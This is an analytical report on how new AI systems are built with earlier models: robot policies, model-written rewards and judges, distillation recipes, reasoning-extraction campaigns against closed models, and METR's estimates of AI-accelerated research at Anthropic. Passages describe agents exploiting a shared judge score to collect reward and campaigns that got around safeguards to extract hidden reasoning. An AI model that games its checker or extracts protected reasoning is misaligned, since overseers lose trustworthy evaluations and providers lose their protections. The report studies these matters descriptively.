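Between 5 and 50 demonstrations, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 10 on the instruction tasks and from 38 to 4 on the long ones. On the instruction tasks this is mostly a ceiling effect, since the policy with the small model failed 2.7 times as often as the one with the large model after 5 demonstrations and 3.1 times as often after 50. On the long tasks this ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.3, so the large model's advantage did shrink.

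The largest model's lead grew with more demonstrations on a different benchmark, where the policies had to work in kitchens unlike those they had trained in. It led the best smaller model by 5 points with 30 demonstrations per task and by 9 with 100. The largest model also did best when the team changed the objects or surroundings in the tabletop tasks without retraining, succeeding 45.1% of the time, while the others succeeded at most 31.3% of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that web data helps policies handle objects they haven't seen. Demonstrations seem to replace the language model's contribution fairly quickly in situations they cover, and more slowly, if at all, in unfamiliar ones.

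Robot data can replace some of it too. Yu and colleagues had a real two-armed robot plug in a phone charger. The policy with the largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one with the 2-billion-weight model succeeded in 4. A third policy, built on a smaller model already trained on a lot of robot data, succeeded in 8. When the team moved the charger or the socket, the three policies succeeded in 8, 5 and 7 of 15 trials, in the same order. With so few trials, the difference between the largest model and the robot-trained one could easily be due to chance.

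All these policies started from a language model, so the study can't show what happens when a policy starts without one. The models it compares also came from different developers, and the largest received more image tokens per observation.

The head start from robot pretraining can also disappear. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) used 10,000 demonstrations to train a robot arm to move chess pieces. Models with and without earlier robot training improved along the same curve, and both reached 60%. The comparison covered only the largest dataset, and both models started from PaliGemma, but the result resembles the ImageNet one.

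Video can also provide a starting point. The policy in *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) began with the weights of Wan, a video generator. Without broad robot pretraining, it succeeded on 94.70% of standard tabletop tasks but only 57.21% of a stress-test version. Robot pretraining raised the stress-test result to 93.70%. Wan's own training involved language, since it learned to make videos from written descriptions. In *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026), training on first-person video helped most when only a quarter of the robot data was available, so language models aren't the only starting point whose benefit shrinks with more data.

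These experiments don't quite test Sutton's argument, because demonstrations aren't the agent's own experience. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), another survey, reports that policies trained on rewards surpass their demonstrators within hours of real practice on a single task. A direct test would let two policies practise until they stopped improving, one starting with inherited weights and the other with random weights. The policy with random weights would probably need easier tasks or intermediate rewards at first.

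### Rewards that language models write

A language model can supply those intermediate rewards without passing any of its weights to the agent. To teach a simulated hand to open a door, for example, a program might award points for approaching the handle, more for gripping it, and still more as the door moves. Writing such programs takes a lot of trial and error, because the agent optimises exactly what the program measures.

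In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 read the simulator's code and wrote several reward programs, and the system trained a separate policy on each. The system kept the program whose policy did best on the benchmark's own measure of success, gave GPT-4 a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and asked for a better version. The final rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set and on 15 of 20 in another. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 still did so on most tasks in the first set.

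The comparison was with rewards that people had written, so it shows that a language model can write rewards, often better ones, but not that a language model is needed to write them. People had also written the measure of success used to choose which program to keep.

Language models can also help an agent find its first successes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes RLingua, a system in which a language model writes a rough control program to guide exploration. With this guidance, the policy learned tasks on which the same reinforcement learning algorithm failed by itself. An agent can become better than the program if the program only leads it to useful situations, but if training also pushes the agent to imitate the program, the program's mistakes can limit further improvement.

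A reward program can have flaws whose effects get worse with more training. For example, a simulated walker might earn a high reward for speed by using a gait that nobody asked for. Some newer systems therefore use a vision-language model to check videos of the trained policy against the instruction. This only helps if the check is independent of the reward. GROVE, a system that Dong and colleagues describe, uses the same score for the check and as part of the reward, so a policy that learned to exploit the score would also pass the check. Another system, ROOT, uses a panel of models that is not given the reward program, but the panel still rated one method favourably even though its gait was inaccurate.

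Judges make mistakes even when nothing is exploiting those mistakes. In World-Env, which trains a robot policy inside a learned video simulator, using an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the judge improved the policy little and could make it worse at harder tasks. The model became a useful judge after it was trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures. In SOAR, only 63% of the attempts the judge labelled successful actually were, but retraining on those attempts still improved the robots. As with verifiers for text, a poor judge can help as long as the attempts it accepts are better than the average attempt.

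### Agents that practise on tasks a model sets

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) combined all of these roles in one agent for video games. Google DeepMind's team started with the weights of Gemini Flash-Lite and trained the agent on recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly came from people. Without training on games, Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at only 7.0%.

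Newer models do better at direct control, but they may still rely on specialised models. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), OpenAI's model could approve or replace movements that a trained robot policy proposed, and 85.6% of the executed steps came from the robot policy.

The SIMA Team then placed the agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never trained on. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable from the current situation. Another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent trained on its own scored attempts, with no human demonstrations of the game.

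The team first measured improvement on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or opening a workshop's menu. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. However, the judge that scored these results had also trained the agent. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the judge's biases, much as a model trained repeatedly against a biased verifier picks up the verifier's bias.

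A second test depended less on the Gemini judge. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini set, a person told it what to do next in order to advance through the game. It got much further than it had before practising and built a shelter within an hour. The agent also practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model. It then did better on most tasks in generated natural scenes, though Gemini scored those too.

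The agent kept improving as it gathered its own experience. The experiment compared it with the same agent before practice, which shows that the practice helped but not that a language model had to organise it. A person could have set the tasks and scored the videos, though more slowly.

These agents still depend on people to set up their worlds. Game developers built ASKA, and the SIMA Team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences. In OMNI-EPIC, another system that Dong and colleagues review, a language model does more of this work. It writes new tasks and their surroundings as code, with no fixed goal, and a model of what people find interesting selects which to keep. New tasks build on those the agent has already learned, and starting each policy from an earlier one considerably raised the agent's success rate.

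OMNI-EPIC has trouble detecting its own errors, though. When an agent keeps failing a task, the success checks don't show whether the task is too hard for now or impossible because the language model built the scene badly, and both kinds of task end up in the same archive. In an earlier system, RoboGen, 19 of the 155 tasks produced failed because of errors in the scene or the reward. GenSim had a person check each task before adding it to its library.

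Language models now write large numbers of environments for agents that work with software. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000, each with its own database, for agents that learn to use software tools, while two collections made by people contained three and five. In *MintAct* (2026), a coding agent revises each environment and its tasks until the tasks can be solved. A single language model then both checks whether the agent being trained has completed the tasks and provides the reward. This method has the same weakness as GROVE, because an agent that fools the checker also gets the reward.

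These environments also have human sources. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several generators that start from GitHub or other collections of human-written software. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) points out that the method works only where someone can specify the environment as a program. A booking website is much easier to specify this way than the feel of a plug sliding into a socket.

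Robots practising in the physical world need people for more basic reasons. Two systems in Dong and colleagues' survey let real robots practise without resetting the scene, by choosing a next task that the scene allows, but people still have to pick up objects that the robots drop or overturn. In a newer system, ENPIRE, a coding agent wrote the safety limits, the reset procedure and the reward from a few minutes of demonstrations, though people still assessed the reward while the agent refined it. Agents then revised the training code until the robots succeeded almost every time at delicate two-handed tasks.

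Language models can also supply demonstrations. In one study that the survey cites, a frontier model produced them by controlling a real robot arm. A policy trained on half human and half generated demonstrations succeeded as often as one trained on the same total number of human demonstrations. This is good evidence that language models can reduce the human work needed to train a robot, but no evidence that they are required.

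### Captions for video and world models

A model that generates video from text has to learn which words go with which images and movements. Most videos come with poor descriptions or none, so developers often use a vision-language model to write captions. The video model is trained on these captions but does not use the captioner's weights.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-VL to describe professional footage, then used its captions to train the video generator Wan2.2 further. Afterwards, Wan2.2 could follow prompts of up to 400 words more faithfully and respond to instructions such as "dolly zoom", a shot in which the camera moves while the lens zooms the opposite way. A comparison with the original Wan2.2 can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the extra footage. The captioner had also learned from critiques written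 by human annotators, and its quality dropped when those critiques were inaccurate or incomplete.

*VIVECaption* (2026) reports that vision-language models describe things that aren't in the picture, and that training on these mismatched captions makes image and video models worse. *Moving Alphabet* (2026) compared the effects of wrong and missing details in captions, using artificial videos whose contents were known exactly. It trained 35 models on the same videos with different combinations of the two faults. For captions of limited quality, making the details correct improved every measured attribute more than including more of them did, because a wrong detail teaches the model a false connection rather than just leaving something out.

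The controlled experiment shows that accurate captions help, but the researchers didn't need a language model to write them because they already knew what each video contained.

Written instructions also give a robot only limited guidance on how to move. *Being-M0.7* (2026) controls a humanoid robot with the help of a model that predicts video and motion. With those predictions, the robot succeeded in 128 of 180 simulated trials. When the researchers replaced the predictions with features of the written instruction alone, it succeeded in 105. The robot still received its current camera images and body position.

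Captions should matter less as an agent collects its own data, although none of these experiments measured that. A robot can record the motor command that came before each change in the scene, which gives a world model more precise information about the cause than a sentence could. Even video from other sources may not need captions for this purpose. *Physical AI* describes a robot model, GR00T N1, that learns from unlabelled video by inferring the actions between frames. A robot that takes instructions in words still needs those actions connected to language, but people can provide that connection too, as players did for SIMA 2 by describing their own games.

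## What developers disclose about building new models from old ones

Technical reports and company statements show how developers use existing models to build new ones at full scale, though each company chooses what to reveal. The most detailed accounts come from companies that release their models' weights, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi in China and Nvidia in the United States.

### Where other models come in

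Developers disclose the least about pretraining text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The cloud company VESSL AI reports that Xiaomi used 27 trillion for MiMo-V2-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 and 33 trillion for the two versions of the model. These totals don't show how much of the text was written by earlier models. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which compares several open model families, gives only rough levels, such as a moderate share of synthetic text in the 36 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. SK Telecom discloses more about its sources. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the model's 8.2 trillion tokens include new synthetic data from "stronger open-source models" and from the company's own models.

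*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that Meta pretrained using a larger model, Muse Spark, as its teacher. During Muse Spark's own pretraining, Meta recorded its scores for the 256 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of 202,048. Muse Glimmer trained with those scores until the last 5% of its pretraining, when it switched to the text alone. Muse Spark's training required computing the scores anyway, so reusing them probably avoids most of the extra computation of running a teacher. Meta also stopped using the scores when training moved on to long texts and agent tasks, because they were less reliable there.

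Developers reveal more about post-training. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* summarises the main open recipes. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, covers Moonshot's latest model, and *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds a detail about Nvidia's. *OPD*, a set of personal notes by brenchcc, describes the purpose of the distillation in GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

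| Model | Date | Part that other models play after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | January 2026 | About six specialists teach the final model |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Distillation between stages restores skills lost during reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists teach the final model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | More than ten specialists teach over two rounds, and an earlier version of the student covers subjects without a specialist |
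| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Nine specialists teach the final model |

Kimi K3's nine specialists cover three areas (general, agent and coding tasks) at three levels of reasoning effort. The published summary of the older Kimi K2 mentions no specialist stage, but Moonshot generated a large amount of practice data for agents.

### Why developers train specialists and merge them

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash, divides the later training among several copies of one model. Each specialist copy trains on examples from one subject, then goes through reinforcement learning in that subject. Another copy, with more general training, becomes the student. It attempts problems from every subject, and the specialist in each subject scores the tokens in the student's attempts. The developer then releases the student and no longer needs the specialists.

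The older method was a single run of reinforcement learning on all subjects. According to Interconnects, such runs became expensive, and beyond a certain point, improving a model's mathematics could weaken its programming or agent skills. Training separate specialists is also easier to organise, because each team can work on its subject without waiting for the others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small version of this approach with two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, which the developers trained and tested independently.

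DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with this method. Its researchers write that distillation avoids the loss of performance they associate with mixed training and with merging specialists' weights. Solar Open 2's developers decided against training on text written by the specialists because the model would get no practice with its own mistakes, which would most hurt a model that has to work in every subject. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains that each attempt goes to exactly one teacher, so using twelve specialist teachers at this stage takes no more computation than using one.

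Developers differ in how much the student learns from each token. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because estimates from only the token the student wrote were noisy and often made training unstable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that has seven specialists and uses only the probability of the token the student wrote, which takes far fewer computing resources.

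The method is popular but may not be the best one. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on existing text did as well and merging the weights recovered most of the gains. In its own experiments with models that handle images and text, merging alone closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the specialists. Another team closed less than half of the gap with a plain average of text specialists. Microsoft also used three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, but combined them by training on their written reasoning and then doing more reinforcement learning.

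Most of these teachers belong to the same generation as the student. They start from the same pretrained model as the student and gain their extra skill from examples and reinforcement learning within the same project. Merging them combines the specialists' skills in one model but adds no new ones. Because the models share a starting point, this is also the kind of distillation in which hidden traits pass most easily, so a fault that one specialist picks up could reach the final model.

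An earlier generation of model, or another company's model, is more likely to contribute through the examples on which the specialists first train. DeepSeek calls its examples "high-quality, domain-specific data", which could describe text written by people or by models.

### Parts that developers have replaced

People once did much of the work in these recipes that models do now. In OpenAI's InstructGPT method of 2022, people wrote the example answers and ranked the model's attempts. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks that human-written examples now play a small part and that models' rankings probably outnumber human ones. DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers on tasks that a simple program can't check, with only a small set of human annotations to guide it.

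The change shows that models can replace people in these jobs at lower cost, and that people can do the jobs too, at least for a model of InstructGPT's ability. It is harder to tell whether people could still write enough good examples for an agent that works on a software project for hours. A company that had to hire programmers for all of this work would certainly pay much more.

Moonshot moved in the other direction with Kimi K3. Developers often start a model's image-processing part from SigLIP, an existing network trained to match pictures with text, but Moonshot trained this part from random weights. According to the study notes *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis, the result matched the version that started from SigLIP on vision tests, and its training was more stable. As with ImageNet, a commonly used pretrained part turned out to be unnecessary, at least for a developer with a very large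 collection of images and text.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Google has disclosed the most about its open-weight Gemma models. It used a larger teacher model, which it doesn't identify, in both the pretraining and the later training of Gemma 3, according to *The Future of Facts*. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says the Gemma 4 report describes a similar method for the later stages.

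The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI describes distillation as a widely used technique and offers business customers tools for distilling its models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, first described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the rewritten answers become training data. OpenAI and Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Issue Brief* (2026) gives two legitimate uses of distillation by leading developers: making smaller versions of their best models and adapting models to specialised fields such as the life sciences.

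In most of these examples, developers used a large model to help train a smaller or narrower one. Their statements give no figures for how much of a new flagship model's training data came from the previous flagship.

### Accusations of copying

Companies also distill models built by other companies, sometimes against those companies' wishes. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported "distillation attacks" by Chinese companies. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google also reported a single campaign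 of over 100,000 requests, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress.

If each of Anthropic's 16 million interactions produced 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain its latest model, too little to replace pretraining. But 16 million interactions is 20 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to turn an ordinary Qwen model into a strong reasoner in 2025. Data on this scale could make a large difference in later training if it was well chosen and one company had most of it.

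In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning that its models write before their final answers. OpenAI linked a central part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI can see account records that outsiders can't, but it is also accusing a competitor.

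This campaign began in early July and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, which limits how much the campaign could have helped to train that model. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), reports a burst of 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, counting attempts rather than successes. That burst came after the launch, so it can't have helped to train the launched version.

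China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). That threat doesn't answer the factual claims about distillation. Moonshot's technical report attributes Kimi K3's specialists to the company's own work, as genaiassembling notes, but this doesn't rule out distillation, because a company could use a rival's answers for early fine-tuning and its own specialists later. Finbarr Timbers, a researcher who until recently worked on the open Olmo models, told Interconnects that he suspects Chinese laboratories do both.

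Developers outside China also use distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry standard, and its use through closed services a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo was distilled from a mixture of open and closed ones. The article also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI distilled from OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about this in court, he first replied that AI companies generally distil.

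### OpenAI's safety argument

On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented unauthorised copying as a safety problem. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), the concern is that a student, meaning a model trained on another model's answers, may acquire the original's skills without its protections. A model that can find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and one that assists biologists could also assist someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The original might refuse harmful requests, but a student trained only on its answers to permitted requests would practise the skill without any examples of refusal.

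The argument is plausible and doesn't depend on OpenAI's commercial motives, but the company's new usage rules go further than the argument requires. According to 日本時事新聞, customers may not use OpenAI's models or their output to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data for an AI system meant to replace OpenAI's own. The reported rule has no exception for a competitor with equally good safeguards. It also covers most of the ways a language model can help train a successor, apart from supplying weights, so OpenAI evidently considers that help valuable.

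OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Anthropic had announced similar limits on 12 October and estimated that they reduced the reasoning extracted through its own services by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Both companies' limits require some legitimate developers to change their software.

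### How much a paid interface gives away

A customer of a closed model normally receives its written answer and perhaps a summary of its reasoning, but not its token probabilities. A rival therefore can't use the on-policy distillation that developers use with their own specialist models, since even the less demanding version in *Motif 3* needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. A rival can still train on the written answers, and the disagreement is over how much the hidden reasoning would add.

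OpenAI tested this with a teacher of about GPT-6 Astra's ability that carried out programming and defensive security tasks. Two copies of the same student trained on the teacher's work, one with summaries of its reasoning and the other with the full text. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two security tests, with the largest allowance for reasoning:

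| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full reasoning helped in every row, but reinforcement learning raised the weaker student from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, well above the other student's score before reinforcement learning. With a small reasoning allowance, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0% to 13.6%. OpenAI concludes that protecting the full reasoning limits the transfer of skills, and it is still testing other students and training methods.

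*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring. It reports that, after further reinforcement learning, data that ordinary customers can obtain improved reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. Its results may differ from OpenAI's because of the skills tested or the amount of reinforcement learning, which was light in OpenAI's experiment. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, hiding the reasoning mainly adds to a rival's training costs.

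Both of OpenAI's student models had a teacher, so the gap between them measures the value of better teaching, not what a student could learn alone. The comparison doesn't include a third student trained without a teacher but with more reinforcement learning, which would help show whether a teacher is needed.

### Model-written text on the web

Even a developer who never uses a model to generate training data will get some model-written text from the web. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted model-written articles, answers and code in large quantities, often without a label. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. Such a filter can catch a site that publishes thousands of near-identical pages, but it will probably miss a well-edited article that a person wrote with a model's help.

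Even if model-written pages made up only 1% of a collection of 32 trillion tokens, they would contain 320 billion tokens, more than the roughly 300 billion on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Few language models trained on recent web text can therefore serve as examples of systems built without earlier ones. A clean test would need text from before 2023, selected without relying on a language model's ratings, unlike the text in FineWeb-Edu.

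This exposure is weak evidence of dependence, however, since DeepSeek regards the text it filters out as a hazard.

### What the gap between open and closed models can show

The new limits on access could work as a natural experiment on how much open-weight developers relied on the hidden reasoning of closed models. If they relied on it heavily, they should now fall further behind.

Before the limits, how far open models trailed closed ones depended on the skill. DeepSeek placed its V4 model about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. In July, Moonshot's own *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the Kimi K3 model below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put it within three points of Claude Fable 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a much larger gap in a simulated cyberattack, which Kimi K3 completed once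 in ten attempts and the strongest closed models completed six or seven times. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a newer open model that comes close to closed ones on agent tasks but trails them in advanced science.

This pattern has several possible causes. Agent tasks may be easy to learn from a rival's output, but they are also easy to practise on, because a program can often check the result. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated computing environments to train and test Kimi K3, according to genaiassembling, so it clearly did a lot of its own reinforcement learning. Open developers also read each other's reports and reuse each other's designs. Where they lag, a lack of computing power or expert data may be as much the cause as the lack of a good teacher model.

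The same causes make the natural experiment hard to interpret. The limits are only weeks old, new models take months to train, and data that companies collected earlier remains usable. Developers can switch to open-weight teacher models, as SK Telecom has already done. OpenAI also supports stricter controls on chip exports. If those controls take effect at the same time, a slowdown in China could be due to fewer chips.

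Comparing progress on particular skills would be more informative. If access to closed models mattered, progress should slow most in skills that are hard to check automatically, where a teacher model's reasoning is hard to replace, and least in skills that a model can practise against a test suite. It should also slow more at companies that had used closed models heavily than at similar companies that hadn't, though outsiders rarely know which companies had.

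Even a clear slowdown would show only that trailing laboratories depend on the leading ones to keep up. The leading laboratories have no stronger outside model to learn from, and they continue to improve. They may still depend on their own earlier models, and the limits on outside customers don't affect that use.

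## Measurements of language models doing AI research

Leading laboratories also use their models to do AI research, and that work could be necessary for building a successor even if the successor uses none of the models' text or weights. Because the finished system may show no trace of this help, the evidence has to come from the laboratories and from experiments in which language models design other AI systems.

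### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In early November, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an assessment of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

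The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

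AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place unreleased models on the timeline by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. METR didn't ask to try those models itself.

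Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, and METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 is probably the misleading figure. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

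The index covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR cautions that the acceleration may not extend to messier work, as reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Much of AI research isn't well specified, so a faster rise in benchmark scores doesn't prove that the models are becoming better researchers at the same rate.

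### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%. It also thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would slow down without language models doing research. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The progress it now makes in a year would take 20 months. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, a year's progress would take less than 16 months without AI. The delay would be longer if each improved model sped up work on the next. On METR's central estimates, though, language models save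 Anthropic months of work that people could also have done.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

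Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, though less than a factor of 2. A confidential version put the central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

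Few people outside the company had predicted this. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Still, the evidence covers one company over one year. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says information on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

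### What a doubling implies about the researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

A model's ability depends on its training compute and how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Suppose each used to double once a year, for two doublings in total. Progress at twice that pace would mean four doublings a year. If training compute still supplied only one, better algorithms would have to supply three, so the search for algorithms would have to go three times as fast. If algorithms had originally supplied two doublings a year, the search would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

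Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the speed of discovery takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adds an allowance for easier ideas being found first, and arrives at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. A tenfold speed-up in this sense is more than the help of nine colleagues, because each researcher could in effect do ten days of thinking, reading and typing in one.

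Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the other end, with the code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged 8 times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, code output has grown by a factor M, and nothing else has become faster, a standard economic model gives their total speed-up as

U = M^β.

If half of work time is spent on coding, an eightfold increase in code gives a speed-up of √8, or about 2.8 times. Kwa prefers a figure of 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also write longer code for the same job. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from an earlier trial, then output has grown by 4.4 times and the speed-up is only about 2.

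Kwa's 2.5 is far below Cotra's 10. Part of the gap may be real, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and covers only coding, and the models have improved since. But in the simple model above, 2.5 times the labour gives 1.6 times as many discoveries. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast as before, which is the low end of what METR thinks possible. So either AI was already speeding up a lot of work besides coding, or its help grew very quickly over the summer, or the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

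Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything.

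There are good reasons to doubt self-reports about how useful AI is. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff have now. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

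### How much of the work Claude leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different kind of measure, the share of research tasks that a language model carries out, with results from inside the company.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

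The ratings use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement, through assisting, collaborating and leading, to full autonomy. AI leads when it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led over 90% of the work in August, and did none of it fully autonomously.

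A share of tasks is hard to convert into a speed-up. If the 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, staff would get through their work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A tenfold speed-up would therefore have to come mostly from the tasks on which Claude only collaborates, by cutting the human time they take to a small fraction. The measure also doesn't show how much each task matters. For example, choosing what the next model should be is a tiny share of the work but may determine whether the rest is worth doing.

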